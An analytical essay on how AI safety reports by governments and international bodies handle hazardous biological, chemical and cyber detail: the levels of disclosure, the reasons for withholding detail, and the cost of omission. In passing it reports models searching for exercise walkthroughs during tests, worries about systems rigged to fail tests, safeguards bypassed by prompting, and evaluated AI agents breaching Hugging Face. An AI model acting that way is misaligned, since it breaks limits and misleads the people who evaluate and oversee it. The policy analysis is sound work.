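# How government and international AI safety reports handle hazardous detail

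## The reports, their authors and the reasons for leaving detail out

Government and international AI safety reports are public documents in which officials, or experts working at governments' request, describe what advanced AI models can do and what harm could follow. Much of what they cover is biology, chemistry and computer security, where the same knowledge can help a hospital laboratory or an attacker. The writers therefore have to include enough detail for a minister or a hospital to act on the warning, without giving attackers instructions.

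Some of these reports review other people's published research, and the main example is the International AI Safety Report. Others give the results of tests that an institute ran itself, as the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) have done. Leaving a dangerous passage out of a review removes one convenient copy of something that is already public elsewhere, whereas an institute that ran its own test may hold the only copy and could keep the information from becoming public by leaving it out.

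### Who commissions, controls and reads the reports

The International AI Safety Report grew out of the AI Safety Summit that the British government held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Britain commissioned the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to lead the work as Chair, and its AI institute supplied the secretariat for the first full edition, the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2025). The founding rules, the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), give the Chair the final say on content and wording. Governments nominate an advisory panel that comments on drafts, and a member who still objects to the near-final text can have the objection noted in a footnote or an appendix. The rules make the drafting process open, subject to government confidentiality and security classification, and they include no separate procedure for passages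 that might help an attacker.

By the second edition, according to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), the panel gave only technical feedback and the writing team, under the Chair, had "full discretion". The outside reviewers included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The report is written for policymakers and offers them evidence but no recommendations. Few policymakers would have any use for a laboratory protocol, so some details are easy to leave out.

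UK AISI is part of a government ministry, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The AI Safety Institute (2024), as it was then called, set out its methods and publishing policy in *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations*, dated 9 February 2024. It chooses models by their estimated risk and tests them before and after release. It is not a regulator, does not certify any model as safe, and leaves release decisions to the companies. It shares its findings with developers so they can fix weaknesses and with officials so they can prepare, and it publishes a selection. Developers do not see everything either, and in the AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, a post from October 2024, staff wrote that they were still working out how much to share with companies without revealing their full method.

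The American centre is part of NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, became CAISI in June 2025 and was renamed CAISSI in autumn 2026. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page, its mandate is to make voluntary agreements with developers and to lead "unclassified evaluations" of risks such as cyberattack, biological harm and chemical weapons. It also assesses foreign models. It is under closer political control than its British counterpart. When CAISI announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, it added that it had renegotiated earlier agreements to reflect the commerce secretary's directives. The Associated Press, in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research. It also reported,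 citing two former officials, that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

### Terms

An *information hazard* is a risk that arises because true information spreads. For example, a school creates one if it posts the correct code for its bicycle shed on its website.

*Uplift* is how much better people do a task with an AI model than with some baseline, such as internet search. Suppose 20 of 40 people bake a loaf successfully using a search engine, and 28 of another 40 succeed using a model. The uplift is 20 percentage points, but that figure depends heavily on the baseline. Madison Alder's FedScoop article *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) explained uplift as help beyond what the user already knows. By that definition, if only 8 in 40 would have succeeded from memory, the uplift is 50 points. Uplift can also be negative.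 The AI Safety Institute found that models could sometimes coach users better than a web search, but it warned that they were also frequently wrong and might make a novice less capable.

A *proxy task* is a harmless task that testers use in place of a dangerous one because it needs similar skills. A driving instructor who has a learner park between traffic cones is using a proxy for parking between other people's cars, though a learner who does well with cones may still do badly in traffic. The AI Security Institute says that proxies are used because trying out large-scale harm directly would be dangerous, and that experts then have to show that the proxy tracks the skill of concern.

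An *expert baseline* is the score that human specialists reach on the same test as the model. Without one, a good score can look mediocre. For example, a model that names 60% of the birds in a photo quiz has done better than ornithologists who named 55%. The value of the comparison depends on whether the specialists could use the internet, how long they had, and whether they had any reason to try hard.

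A *private test* is one whose questions or tasks the testers keep secret, either to prevent misuse or to stop developers from training models on the answers. NIST began a private testing programme in July 2026. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, it covers quantum science, genomics and public safety video, and developers cannot see the data. NIST wants the scores to be meaningful, and nothing in that description suggests it is worried about attackers.

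### Five levels of detail

Reports differ in how much detail they reveal, and five levels are enough to describe most cases. For example, an imaginary report might cover models that help with a school experiment in which a pupil puts a spot of ink on a strip of filter paper, stands the strip in water and watches the dyes climb at different speeds. The report could stop at any of the levels below (the figures are invented).

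| Level | What the writer does | What the reader sees |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Names the risk | AI models could do pupils' practical chemistry homework for them. |
| 2 | Describes the capability | Models can now explain why an ink separation failed and how to put it right. |
| 3 | Gives a score | The best model got 72% of our questions right. Chemistry teachers averaged 65%. |
| 4 | Describes the test | We set 50 open questions on failed separations, each with a photograph, and teachers marked the answers against a written scheme. |
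| 5 | Publishes the test's content or the attack method | A pupil drew the starting line in ink and it ran up the paper with the sample. What should change? Answer: draw the line in pencil, which does not dissolve. |

All five levels are harmless when the subject is ink, but for a dangerous procedure, level 5 could provide the missing step. Lower levels carry less risk, though not always zero. Even level 1 can create an *attention hazard*, in which a warning points a would-be attacker to an option they had overlooked. An attacker can't learn chemistry from a score, but might learn from it that a model is worth trying. The boundaries between levels are also not sharp, since a sufficiently thorough description of a test starts to reveal its content.

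A single document can contain several levels of detail. In its February 2024 statement, the AI Safety Institute reported that models' accuracy on 101 microbiology questions had risen from about 5% to 60% between 2021 and 2023. This is level 3 with a little of level 4, because the statement gives the size of the question set but no questions or model names. The institute stayed at level 2 on safeguards, the measures developers build in to make a model refuse harmful requests. It wrote that users had got past the safeguards immediately with basic prompting and that more sophisticated techniques took a couple of hours, but it left out the wording that worked.

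The report gave much more detail about its tests for social bias. It printed the prompt for one image test. It also described a test of career advice in which the model was told about a teenager who liked French and history. The model recommended a career as a diplomat 93% of the time when the parents were affluent and 13% of the time when they were less affluent. A reader could try something close to that experiment but could not do the same with the microbiology questions.

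### Four reasons for leaving detail out

The same statement contains a short publishing policy. The institute keeps the details of its methodology confidential "to prevent the risk of manipulation if revealed". It aims to publish "a select portion" of its results, with restrictions on proprietary, sensitive or national security information. The policy gives several reasons for withholding detail and does not define "sensitive", so a reader who notices a gap in a later report cannot tell from the policy which reason applies.

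The most obvious reason to leave detail out is to prevent misuse. Testers learn how a model could help someone cause harm and how to remove its safeguards, and an attacker could use either kind of knowledge directly. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation department (ISED), lists datasets with safety-critical information and some findings from adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) among the things evaluators may need to withhold. Evaluators can cut the dangerous content, or test with a proxy so that there is less to cut. Delaying publication usually helps little, because a laboratory method that works this year will still work next year. Software flaws are a partial exception because engineers can fix them.

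Keeping tests valid is a separate reason for leaving detail out, as the ink experiment shows. If the 50 questions leaked, an attacker would gain nothing from knowing that the line should be in pencil. But the next model might have the questions and answers in its training data, and it would then score close to 100% without being any better at diagnosing a failed experiment. A leak can also invalidate a test while a model is taking it. CAISI's staff caught models searching the internet for walkthroughs of cyber exercises they were supposed to be solving, which NIST calls solution contamination.

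Test results can also be manipulated downward, since a developer may prefer a low score on a test of dangerous abilities. The AI Security Institute worried that someone might in future rig a system to fail particular tasks and so hide what it can do. Testers can address validity problems by using new questions and getting companies to promise not to log what they type in. Once testers have retired a harmless question set, they can publish all of it.

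Protecting company secrets matters because the institutes often test models before release, at the developers' invitation. UK AISI gives each major company and each pre-release exercise a code name and limits access to named staff who need it. These secrets tend to expire. A model's existence stops being confidential when it goes on sale, and a company can consent to disclosure earlier. Of the four reasons, this one needs the closest scrutiny, because a company has a commercial interest in withholding unflattering results and the word "proprietary" can be interpreted broadly.

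National security can justify leaving out a passage even if it would teach an attacker no technique. A state institute may choose its tests based on what its government knows about particular groups and their plans, so the choice of test can reveal that knowledge. Writing new test questions or getting the company's consent does not solve this. The usual response is to show the material to people with security clearance or wait until officials declassify it, and the scientists who ran the test may have no say in either.

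More than one reason for leaving detail out can apply to the same passage. FedScoop's article describes DualChem, a chemistry test of 600 expert-curated questions that the company Scale AI built in partnership with the American centre. The questions are dual-use, meaning that the same answer could serve a good purpose or a bad one. Scale tested about 30 models, which were generally right about half the time, and the best scored roughly 67%. Max Fenkell, the company's head of policy, told FedScoop that the data is held out because models "overfit" to widely distributed tests, learning the test rather than the subject. His reason concerns the test's validity, but some of the questions might also need protection against misuse. After a leak, Scale could restore the test's validity by writing 600 new questions, but it could not take back anything dangerous in the old ones.

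### What omission costs

Readers cannot check, reproduce or act on details that a report leaves out. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes acknowledged this in its *Joint Statement on Risk Assessment of Advanced AI Systems* (2024), agreeing that assessments should lead to proportionate countermeasures, be as transparent as possible in method and results, and be reproducible so that independent evaluators can verify them. It also agreed that disclosure should take account of safety, privacy and commercial considerations, but gave no rule for weighing these against transparency.

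The microbiology score of 60% on 101 questions could be alarming or trivial, depending on whether the questions came from a school textbook or from the unwritten know-how of a specialist laboratory, and on how specialists would have scored. The statement gives neither detail. An outside scientist who suspects that the marking was lenient cannot check. A hospital or university does not learn which skill has become easier to acquire, so it cannot tell which of its own precautions to review. The teacher in the ink example has the same problem at level 3, knowing that models score 72% but not which homework to redesign.

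A little more detail can change what a finding means. For the February 2024 statement, the security firm Trail of Bits broke a cyberattack into separate tasks and compared models' performance on them with that of experts. The conclusion was that models might make a novice more capable at a limited number of tasks. The AI Safety Institute also disclosed that the findings rested on the judgement of cyber experts, with no comparison group of people working without a model. That sentence about method doesn't help an attacker, and without it readers could mistake informed opinion for a measurement of uplift.

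There are almost no shared rules on how much detail to publish. Early in 2026, NIST wrote in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that consistent practices for validity, transparency and reproducibility were "only beginning to emerge". Its first draft guidance on measuring uplift, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, came out on 24 November 2026 and is open for comment until 22 February 2027.

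## Summarising other people's evidence: the International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report has come out in five publications, and with no shared rules, its writers have had to decide for themselves how much hazardous detail to pass on in each. The interim edition, Bengio's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), came out in May 2024. The UK government published the first full edition in January 2025. Two short supplements followed that autumn. Bengio, Clare and colleagues' *International AI Safety Report 2025: First Key Update* (2025) covered capabilities and risks, and their *International AI Safety Report 2025: Second Key Update* (2025) covered safeguards. Bengio and colleagues released the second full edition in February 2026, covering evidence published before December 2025.

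The table below places the main statements on the five levels of detail.

| Edition | Field | Statement | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Biology | Models can suggest protocols and help fix experiments, but studies do not clearly show that they beat the internet. | 2 |
| May 2024 | Chemistry | Misuse is a risk, but there is too little research to assess it. | 1 |
| May 2024 | Cyber | Models can hack a very insecure website but fail at attacks with many steps. | 2 |
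| January 2025 | Biology | Raters preferred a model's plans to those of PhD-level experts 72% of the time. | 3 |
| January 2025 | Cyber | One model found 79% of the flaws in a test where an older one found 21%. | 3 |
| October 2025 | Biology | Models beat 94% of tested experts at troubleshooting virology protocols. | 3 |
| November 2025 | Safeguards | Attackers who get ten tries succeed about half the time. | 3 |
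| February 2026 | Biology | A diagram marks the stages of weapons development where AI could help. | 2 |
| February 2026 | Biology | Researchers got past models' filters in several ways, which the text lists. | 5, in outline |
| February 2026 | Cyber | An AI system found 77% of the flaws that a competition's organisers had planted. | 3 and 4 |
| February 2026 | Cyber | An attacker used a model to automate 80–90% of the work in one intrusion. | 3 |

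### Biology and chemistry

The interim edition of May 2024 had little hazardous detail to leave out, because few studies had measured uplift and their results were mixed. A footnote added that it is hard to say how much extra access to information would be dangerous, so even with a good measurement of uplift, a minister would not have known whether to worry. The report did not assess chemical, radiological and nuclear risks because there was too little scientific work on them.

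By January 2025 the report included numerical results, and most of those on language models came from OpenAI's tests of its own o1 model. Besides the 72% result for plans, it reported that raters preferred o1's laboratory instructions to PhD-written ones 80% of the time, up from 55% for the older GPT-4. A chart gave separate scores for several stages of weapons work, and on one stage accuracy rose from 15% to 80% between two models that OpenAI released four months apart. Progress was clearly fast, but the report gave the scores without the questions, so it is much harder to tell what a model that scores 80% would let anyone do.

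The International AI Safety Report cautioned against taking at face value the model's scores of 100% and 80% on simulated versions of later stages. It said that details of the tests were not available, so it was unclear whether they captured the practical difficulties, which have defeated some state weapons programmes. It also noted that OpenAI had not assessed how useful the model was to novices.

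The International AI Safety Report openly acknowledges in its summary box that key evidence about malicious actors, their technical bottlenecks and safety assessments was "kept confidential to prevent misuse". Later, the report adds that confidentiality agreements cover some of the information and that some of it is classified. There is also concern that publication would draw attention to more promising ways of weaponising biology, which is an attention hazard. A minister who read only the box would think that preventing misuse was the only reason for confidentiality, and would have no cause to ask whether the evidence was withheld because of a contract or because the minister's own government had classified it.

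The two supplements instead reported what companies had decided. In November 2025 Bengio and colleagues wrote that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had strengthened their safeguards because testing "could not rule out" misuse for biological weapons. This alerts policymakers to a change without describing any dangerous ability. It is also ambiguous, since a company may be unable to rule out misuse because its model is very capable or because its test is weak. A month earlier, Bengio and colleagues had written that Anthropic and OpenAI lacked definitive evidence that their models had crossed a threshold, whereas Google DeepMind had decided that its model's knowledge amounted to an early warning sign. The shorter November version left out this distinction, although it was harmless and a regulator might have wanted it.

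The 94% figure first appeared in that October supplement, where it referred to "tested subject experts". In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues named the model, OpenAI's o3, and shortened the comparison to "94% of domain experts", which sounds like a claim about virologists in general. The figure is also a ranking, though it's easy to misread as the share of questions the model answered correctly. A model could get most of the questions wrong and still beat 94% of the experts if they did even worse. Neither passage gives the number of experts, the help they were allowed or the model's own score, all of which is level 4 information that an attacker could not use.

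A chart in the February edition needs similar care. It plots models' scores as a percentage of expert performance on tests related to biological and chemical weapons, so 100% means the best model matched the experts. If experts averaged 40% on a test and a model got 44%, the chart would show the model at 110%. The caption explains the scale but does not describe the questions in any of the tests.

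The International AI Safety Report gave less detail about uplift. It cited an Anthropic study in which models without the relevant safeguards provided "substantial assistance" on proxy tasks for acquiring a biological weapon, compared with internet access alone. Earlier studies had found small effects or none, mostly without statistical significance. The writers discounted those studies partly because the samples were small and the participants possibly unrepresentative, and partly because models had since improved. That is a reasonable reading, but readers would need the new study's effect size and sample size to check it, and the passage gives neither. It uses "substantial", a level 2 word, where a number would have carried little risk.

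The February edition also contains a diagram, taken from a 2023 publication by Rose and Nelson, of how someone would develop a biological weapon. Tags mark the tasks where general-purpose AI could help and those where specialised biological tools could. The diagram shows policymakers where to put safeguards without explaining how to do any of the tasks. The January 2025 diagram was safer because it showed the development of an ordinary chemical or biological product, with a note that weapons development runs in parallel. But the text around it was less safe than the 2026 text, because it described stage by stage what AI could contribute, and in more detail.

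### Box 2.3 and the results that nobody published

The clearest explanation of missing evidence in any edition is Box 2.3 of the February 2026 report. Researchers who want to measure how much a model helps a novice make a weapon could break national security law, or the treaties that ban biological and chemical weapons, by running the experiment or publishing the results. The results might also be an information hazard. Researchers therefore usually fall back on a proxy task, such as synthesising a pharmaceutical or culturing low-risk bacteria. Data on how states use AI is also often classified. Bengio and colleagues concluded that these limits add to the uncertainty about the size of the risk.

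The box is useful to policymakers because it shows that paying for more research would close only some of the gaps. A government could fund more proxy studies now, but it would need lawyers to settle what researchers may test, and only governments can declassify their own files. However, the box describes the whole field, and the report does not label individual statements with the reason that applies to them. A reader who later meets a vague sentence can't tell which of the four possible reasons applies.

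A few pages later the writers acknowledged that developers and researchers report some biological and chemical evaluations in varying detail, and that others are "withheld entirely due to sensitivity concerns". They did not say how many results are missing, who holds them or what "sensitivity" covers. The published record makes the risk look too small if testers mostly withhold alarming results, and too large if they mostly withhold dull results that nobody thought worth clearing for release. A review based on public sources cannot correct for either bias without knowing what is missing.

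The chemistry passages are thin largely because there has been little research, and readers shouldn't assume that a large body of secret findings lies behind them. The January 2025 report observed that AI risk assessments often concentrate on pandemic-scale events and overlook chemical weapons and toxins. The February 2026 report found that chemical evaluations had still received less attention than biological ones. Treaty obligations also limit what researchers may test.

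### Details that readers did not need

The February 2026 edition is more specific than it had to be in at least two places. In a passage on access to specialised biological tools, it names a design tool with clear potential for misuse and says that anyone can download it, to show that some tools are restricted and others are not. The January 2025 edition made the same point about the same kind of tool without naming it, so less risky wording already existed in the series.

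The other place is the passage on safeguards, which supports the claim that filters remain imperfect by listing several ways researchers had got past them. The October 2025 supplement had given one such method. A minister needs to know that filters fail, and perhaps how often, but has no use for the wording or the tricks that get past them.

Repeating these two details probably added little danger, because both were already public and the method of getting past a filter may stop working once developers see it. The February edition is a review with full references, so a determined reader could find the tool's name by following a citation. But an official report reaches many more people than a technical paper does, and including an item implies that it matters, which is how an attention hazard arises. Readers would have lost nothing without the tool's name, so even a small danger was enough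 reason to cut it.

The January 2025 edition also has an example, a biology passage that describes, in several sentences with citations, how models might help a buyer get round controls on materials. The 2026 edition reduces this to a phrase about helping malicious actors overcome "technical and regulatory obstacles", which keeps the warning but drops the outline of a method. The 2026 edition is more restrained overall, so its naming of the tool looks more like an oversight than a policy.

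### Why the cyber passages contain more detail

The cyber section of the February 2026 edition is written quite differently from the biology section. It opens with a diagram of the attack chain, the sequence of steps from scouting a target to achieving the attacker's aim. It names companies' AI agents and the competitions in which models have taken part, quotes security firms on recent attacks and describes an experimental kind of malware. A biology section written this way would name outbreaks, laboratories and techniques.

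Bengio and colleagues assessed four threats in a table: phishing and deepfakes, influence operations, the theft of data and passwords, and the development of attacks. For each one, they recorded whether attacks were rising, what evidence there was that attackers had used AI, and how far AI explained the trend. They judged that AI had very likely contributed to the rise in phishing and deepfakes, but was probably secondary to other factors in data theft. Separating the trend from its cause is good practice, and it keeps readers from mistaking a quoted 87% rise in ransomware attacks on industrial organisations for a measurement of AI's effect.

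A similar table isn't possible for biology at present, because the evidence for this one came from real incidents. Security firms and AI developers publish reports on attacks they have detected, often within months. The biology writers had laboratory tests and benchmarks to summarise, but information about real weapons programmes is largely classified. Testing is also easier in computer security, because people can legally practise hacking, while a contest in making biological weapons would be a crime. Thousands of people enter capture-the-flag competitions, where they break into systems built for the purpose, and researchers can enter a model in the same contests.

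Defenders also gain more from detail in cybersecurity. A hospital that learns how criminals are getting in can change its settings or install a patch, but it can do very little with a description of a laboratory technique. The February report applies this when it describes the experimental malware, explaining immediately afterwards that the malware relies on an outside AI service and that the provider can cut it off. The benefit is limited because patching takes time, and the January 2025 report warned that older software and cautious institutions such as hospitals could stay exposed for long periods while attackers moved faster. Even the cyber section describes kinds of attack without including working attack code.

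More detail does not guarantee better evidence. Much of what the threat table quotes comes from companies that sell security products or AI models, and the International AI Safety Report acknowledges that incident reports rarely allow confident attribution. An increase in reported attacks could mean that attackers are using AI or that defenders have become better at detecting attacks.

### The 77% result

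One cyber statistic shows how a harmless detail can change a finding. In a competition run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, teams built AI systems to find and repair software flaws. In October 2025, Bengio and colleagues reported that one system found 77% of the "synthetic" vulnerabilities and patched 61%, across 54 million lines of code. The important detail is the word "synthetic", which means that people created the flaws for the test.

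The February 2026 edition describes the same result in two ways. According to the cyber section, the system found 77% of the vulnerabilities that the organisers had introduced, along with some that nobody had planted. According to the executive summary, an AI agent found "77% of the vulnerabilities present in real software". The software was real, but the percentage covers only the planted flaws. The organisers could calculate it only because they knew how many flaws they had planted, and no one knows how many others a large real program contains.

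The summary is the part that ministers are most likely to read, and it makes the result sound stronger than it was. The section's own summary box adds that the agent ranked in the top 5% of more than 400 mostly human teams, which the body's account of the competition doesn't mention. Fear of helping attackers can't explain these omissions, since the missing phrase "that the organisers had planted" would be useless to them. The writers seem to have been saving space, and official reports probably lose details this way as often as they withhold them deliberately.

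### A finding that events overtook

In February 2026 the International AI Safety Report stated that fully autonomous end-to-end cyberattacks "have not been reported". The closest case was an intrusion that an AI developer reported in November 2025. The developer said that an attacker had used its models to do 80–90% of the work, with people stepping in only at critical decision points. The lack of fully autonomous attacks was consistent with laboratory studies, in which models tended to lose track of long operations and fail to recover from simple errors.

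The finding held for about half a year. In September 2026, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), a press release from a UN expert body, presented an assessment of a break-in that summer. AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. The case differs from the one the February writers had in mind, because no criminal or hostile state had sent the agents. Even so, governments could no longer treat autonomous intrusion as something that happened only in laboratories, and later cyber tests support this conclusion.

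The February report gave its cut-off date, so it made no error about the evidence available by then. But its summary box went slightly beyond that evidence by saying that AI systems "cannot yet execute" cyberattacks autonomously. A lack of reports doesn't establish that they can't, especially when victims and attackers both have reasons to keep quiet. "No public report by December 2025" would have held up better and been just as short.

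### What "unclear" can mean

A review can't report what its sources leave out. If a company publishes a score without the test, the reviewers can report only the score, and if a government classifies a study, they may never learn that it exists. Much of the missing information is described in the text as "unclear", "uncertain" or "difficult to assess". These terms may mean that nobody has studied the question, that experts have studied it and disagree, or that somebody knows the answer and hasn't published it.

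The difference matters because each case calls for a different response. A minister can fund research into an unstudied question or ask for both sides of a disputed one. If the answer is secret, the minister may be able to get it from a security briefing or the company. The surrounding words often show which case applies, as in these examples from the three editions with full risk chapters.

| Edition | Open question | The clue in the text | Probable meaning |
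|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Do models help with hands-on laboratory work? | Existing studies "have not evaluated" it | Unstudied |
| May 2024 | How much could models help to troubleshoot laboratory tasks, compared with internet search? | "Experts disagree" | Disputed |
| May 2024 | Will the next models give uplift? | "insufficient publicly available research" | Unstudied or secret |
| January 2025 | Could robots supply skills that weapons work needs? | "has not been systematically tested" | Unstudied |
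| January 2025 | How well do novices do laboratory work with a model's help? | Evaluations "have not yet been released publicly" | Unpublished, if they exist |
| February 2026 | Do chat interfaces make biological tools more dangerous? | "little research" | Unstudied |
| February 2026 | Does AI mainly help experts or novices? | "ongoing debate" | Disputed |
| February 2026 | Has AI increased the overall scale of cyberattacks? | "establishing causal effects is difficult" | Studied, but the data cannot settle it |
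| February 2026 | How far do material barriers still hold attackers back? | "difficult to assess" | The text does not show |

The cyberattack question belongs in a separate category. Many people have studied the data, much of which is public, but nobody can observe how many attacks there would have been without AI, so more disclosure would help only a little.

The question about material barriers is the most troublesome because so much of the argument about biological risk depends on it. A model that gives excellent laboratory advice adds a lot of danger if most would-be attackers are held back by lack of skill, but little if they are held back by the difficulty of getting equipment and regulated materials. The February report says that some experts consider the remaining barriers significant, which suggests that experts disagree. It also mentions legal limits on testing and classified data,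 which suggests that studies are lacking and that some evidence is secret. All three may contribute to the uncertainty, and a policymaker who wants to reduce it cannot tell from the report where to start.

Writers could easily fix many of these sentences. "We found no public study" and "the company has not published its results" are both short, and neither would help an attacker. But independent scientists without security clearance often can't tell whether nobody has studied a question or a government has studied it in secret, because even the existence of a classified study may be classified. In those cases "we found no public study" is the most they can honestly write, and it is still better than "unclear".

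### How two outside readers used the 2026 edition

*Biological risk and the AI capability shift* (2026), a University of Virginia blog post dated 3 February, reviewed the biology section. Its author accepted most of the section and thought earlier concerns had "materialized into concrete developments", but remained sceptical of the section's account of AI "co-scientists", systems that are supposed to support leading researchers and rediscover unpublished findings. The author did not criticise the section as vague or alarmist.

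The post's omissions are more revealing than its verdict. It repeated the 94% score and called it a "qualitative leap" towards the hands-on knowledge that takes years in a laboratory to acquire. Bengio and colleagues had written more cautiously in February that models could provide some kinds of this knowledge, and in their summary box they had followed the score with a sentence on material barriers and the difficulty of uplift studies. The post left out that sentence and the mixed results of past uplift studies, although it ended by calling for laboratory studies of uplift. It also said that research groups had "deployed" agents capable of "end-to-end workflows", whereas Bengio and colleagues had written that groups had developed agents capable of certain tasks.

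The post did keep one caveat, and even stressed it. The February report had described the first AI-designed virus genome and said in the same sentence that the virus infects bacteria rather than humans. This is only one reader, but it is plausible that readers tend to keep a qualification when it is in the same sentence as the finding, and easily lose it when it comes in the next one. That is a reason for a writer who leaves out the details of a test to put the most important limitation in the same sentence as the score.

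In a briefing also titled *International AI Safety Report 2026*, BISI wrote that the report's cyber findings followed a similar pattern to the biological ones but had "more immediate operational implications". That fits the greater detail in the cyber section, though it may equally reflect criminals' existing use of AI. BISI also expected more conflict between scientific openness and concern about misuse, with researchers under pressure to justify keeping tools and datasets public. It thought biology might become a separate policy track because it needs specialist expertise and already has a treaty. If so, governments may eventually write disclosure rules for biology that don't apply to cyber.

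### The UN panel's version

The United Nations now has a 40-member scientific panel on AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), co-chaired by Bengio and Maria Ressa, published its preliminary report in July. As with the International AI Safety Report, members had full discretion over content and were to avoid prescribing policy, but the panel's scope is much wider than that report's. The *Preliminary Report* page lists seven domains, including health, education, the economy, human rights and culture, and one of the seven combines security with environmental effects.

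The two executive summaries make a fair comparison. The UN panel's summary lists biotechnology, cybersecurity, fraud and disinformation as areas where AI might allow novices to do harm, and reports that criminals have already used AI to assist in cyberattacks. These statements are at level 1 or just above it and include no misuse scores. The February 2026 summary is at level 2 on biology, where it mentions expert-level laboratory instructions, and at level 3 on cyber, where it gives the 77% figure. The UN panel was willing to give numbers elsewhere, since its summary reports that the length of software tasks AI can complete has been doubling every four to seven months.

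A summary that only names biotechnology, as the panel's does, cannot mislead readers about a test score or direct them to a tool, but it also gives a health ministry nothing to plan with. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) quoted Bengio as saying that science cannot currently guarantee that AI will not cause catastrophic harm, including through malicious users. His statement gives governments a reason to take precautions but doesn't help them choose which ones.

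The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI puts detail in thematic briefs, which it publishes between its annual reports. The first brief assessed the Hugging Face breach and separated what the incident showed from what more capable agents might do in future. It also drew practical lessons, including that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity practices. Readers who need to act on a particular risk get a document about that risk, and the annual report can stay general. So far the panel has used this format for an incident that was already public, but a brief on biological weapons would face every constraint in Box 2.3.

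## Publishing biology and chemistry results without the tests

UK AISI writes many of its biology and chemistry tests itself and decides how much of each one the public sees, whereas reviewers can only relay what others have published. Since May 2024, it has usually published the scores and some of the method while keeping the questions private. This works fairly well for written tests of models but much less well for studies of people using models, because the numbers it omits from those studies are the ones policymakers need most.

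### The question sets

UK AISI (2024) published its first technical results in *Advanced AI evaluations at AISI: May update*. Staff put more than 600 private, expert-written questions to five models, which they identified only by colour. The questions covered basic biology from textbooks, advanced biology and advanced chemistry that required knowledge from particular papers or laboratory work, and ways to automate biology, for example with laboratory robots. Some questions were phrased as if by novices and contained misconceptions that the model had to notice, and others were phrased as if by experts working on niche topics.

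The update printed none of the questions but described the expert baseline carefully. The experts had PhDs or relevant work experience, could search the web and had up to an hour for each question. According to a footnote, two experts answered each basic biology question, three answered each question on chemistry and automation, and eleven divided the advanced biology questions among themselves. Most of the models did about as well as the experts. These level 4 details are harmless. Experts with a search engine and up to an hour per question are a demanding comparison, although two experts per question is not many.

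A language model marked the answers, and the update reported its accuracy. In less than 1% of cases, it passed an answer that human markers had failed. It was less reliable on partly correct answers. Its agreement with human markers was 0.52 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Human markers reached 0.8 with one another. Readers could therefore trust the share of fully correct answers more than the share of partly correct ones.

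Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen explained how staff make such question sets in *Early Insights from Developing Question-Answer Evaluations for Frontier AI*. Answers usually run to between 100 and 400 words, so each question needs written guidance on what counts as correct, partly correct or wrong. Staff try the questions on people or models, then revise the questions and guidance together, typically two or three times. When staff test a much stronger model, experts mark 50 of its answers on each set to check that the automated marks still match their own.

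The post also described a problem with expert baselines. Experts earned a flat fee per answer plus a bonus for each correct one, and when a question looked too hard, some typed a short wrong answer and moved on. That lowers the baseline and makes the models look better. An expert score of 38% could therefore mean that the questions were hard or that some experts gave up.

Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen printed the instructions for the marking model almost in full. They replaced two worked examples with the word "redacted", so readers can see where something is missing and other testers can use the rest.

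### Long-form tasks

*Long-Form Tasks*, by Pencharz, Flesch and Sandbrink, describes a test of whether a model can plan an experiment, which short questions don't show. The model writes complete instructions for a laboratory procedure, a task that would take an expert several hours. A second model marks the instructions from 0 to 10 against a rubric in which experts have listed the requirements for each score. To get a 6, an answer must meet every requirement for 6 and for all the lower scores, so a single omission can give an otherwise excellent answer a low score. A score below 5 means that something fundamental is missing and the procedure would fail as written. UK AISI calls answers that score 5 or more "feasible".

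In the published example, the model has to explain how to make a petunia resistant to a pesticide without letting the change spread to other plants. It earns marks first for identifying the enzyme that the pesticide disables, then for putting the new gene in the chloroplasts, which petunias inherit from the mother and so don't pass on in pollen. Further marks depend on the laboratory work and on what to do when it goes wrong. Because the subject is harmless, a reader can see how the method works, down to level 5. The post also names two other tasks, one of them involving a virus that infects people. Naming the virus added nothing to the explanation of the method, since the petunia example was enough.

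The petunia test also revealed a serious weakness in the marking. The automated marker rated 86% of the answers from OpenAI's o1-preview as feasible. Human experts then checked a small sample of answers that the marker had passed and downgraded more than 70% of them, often because the answer failed to name a component that the rubric required. Pencharz and colleagues did not say how many of the downgraded answers fell below 5. If all of them did, and if the sample was typical of o1-preview, no more than about 26% of its answers were feasible. But the researchers wondered whether naming the component mattered. If it didn't, the true figure could be much closer to 86%.

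### What the Trends Report gives and leaves out

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, brings together results from two years of tests on more than 30 AI systems. It says the details of high-risk tasks "are not disclosed", to prevent misuse. In February 2024, AISI had instead given the risk of manipulation as its reason for withholding details. The Trends Report does not identify which tasks count as high-risk, so it is unclear why a particular detail is missing.

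| Result | Given | Missing |
|---|---|---|
| Biology questions | Over 280 questions; experts scored 38%; the best model scored up to 60% higher | The questions; how many experts there were; whether they could search the web |
| Chemistry questions | Over 280 questions; experts scored 48%; models passed them in 2024 | The same details, and the size of the models' lead in the text |
| Protocols written by models | Three tasks, labelled by field; the ten-point scale; feasible protocols from late 2024 | The tasks and rubrics; how often experts agreed with the marker; how many protocols staff tried in a laboratory |
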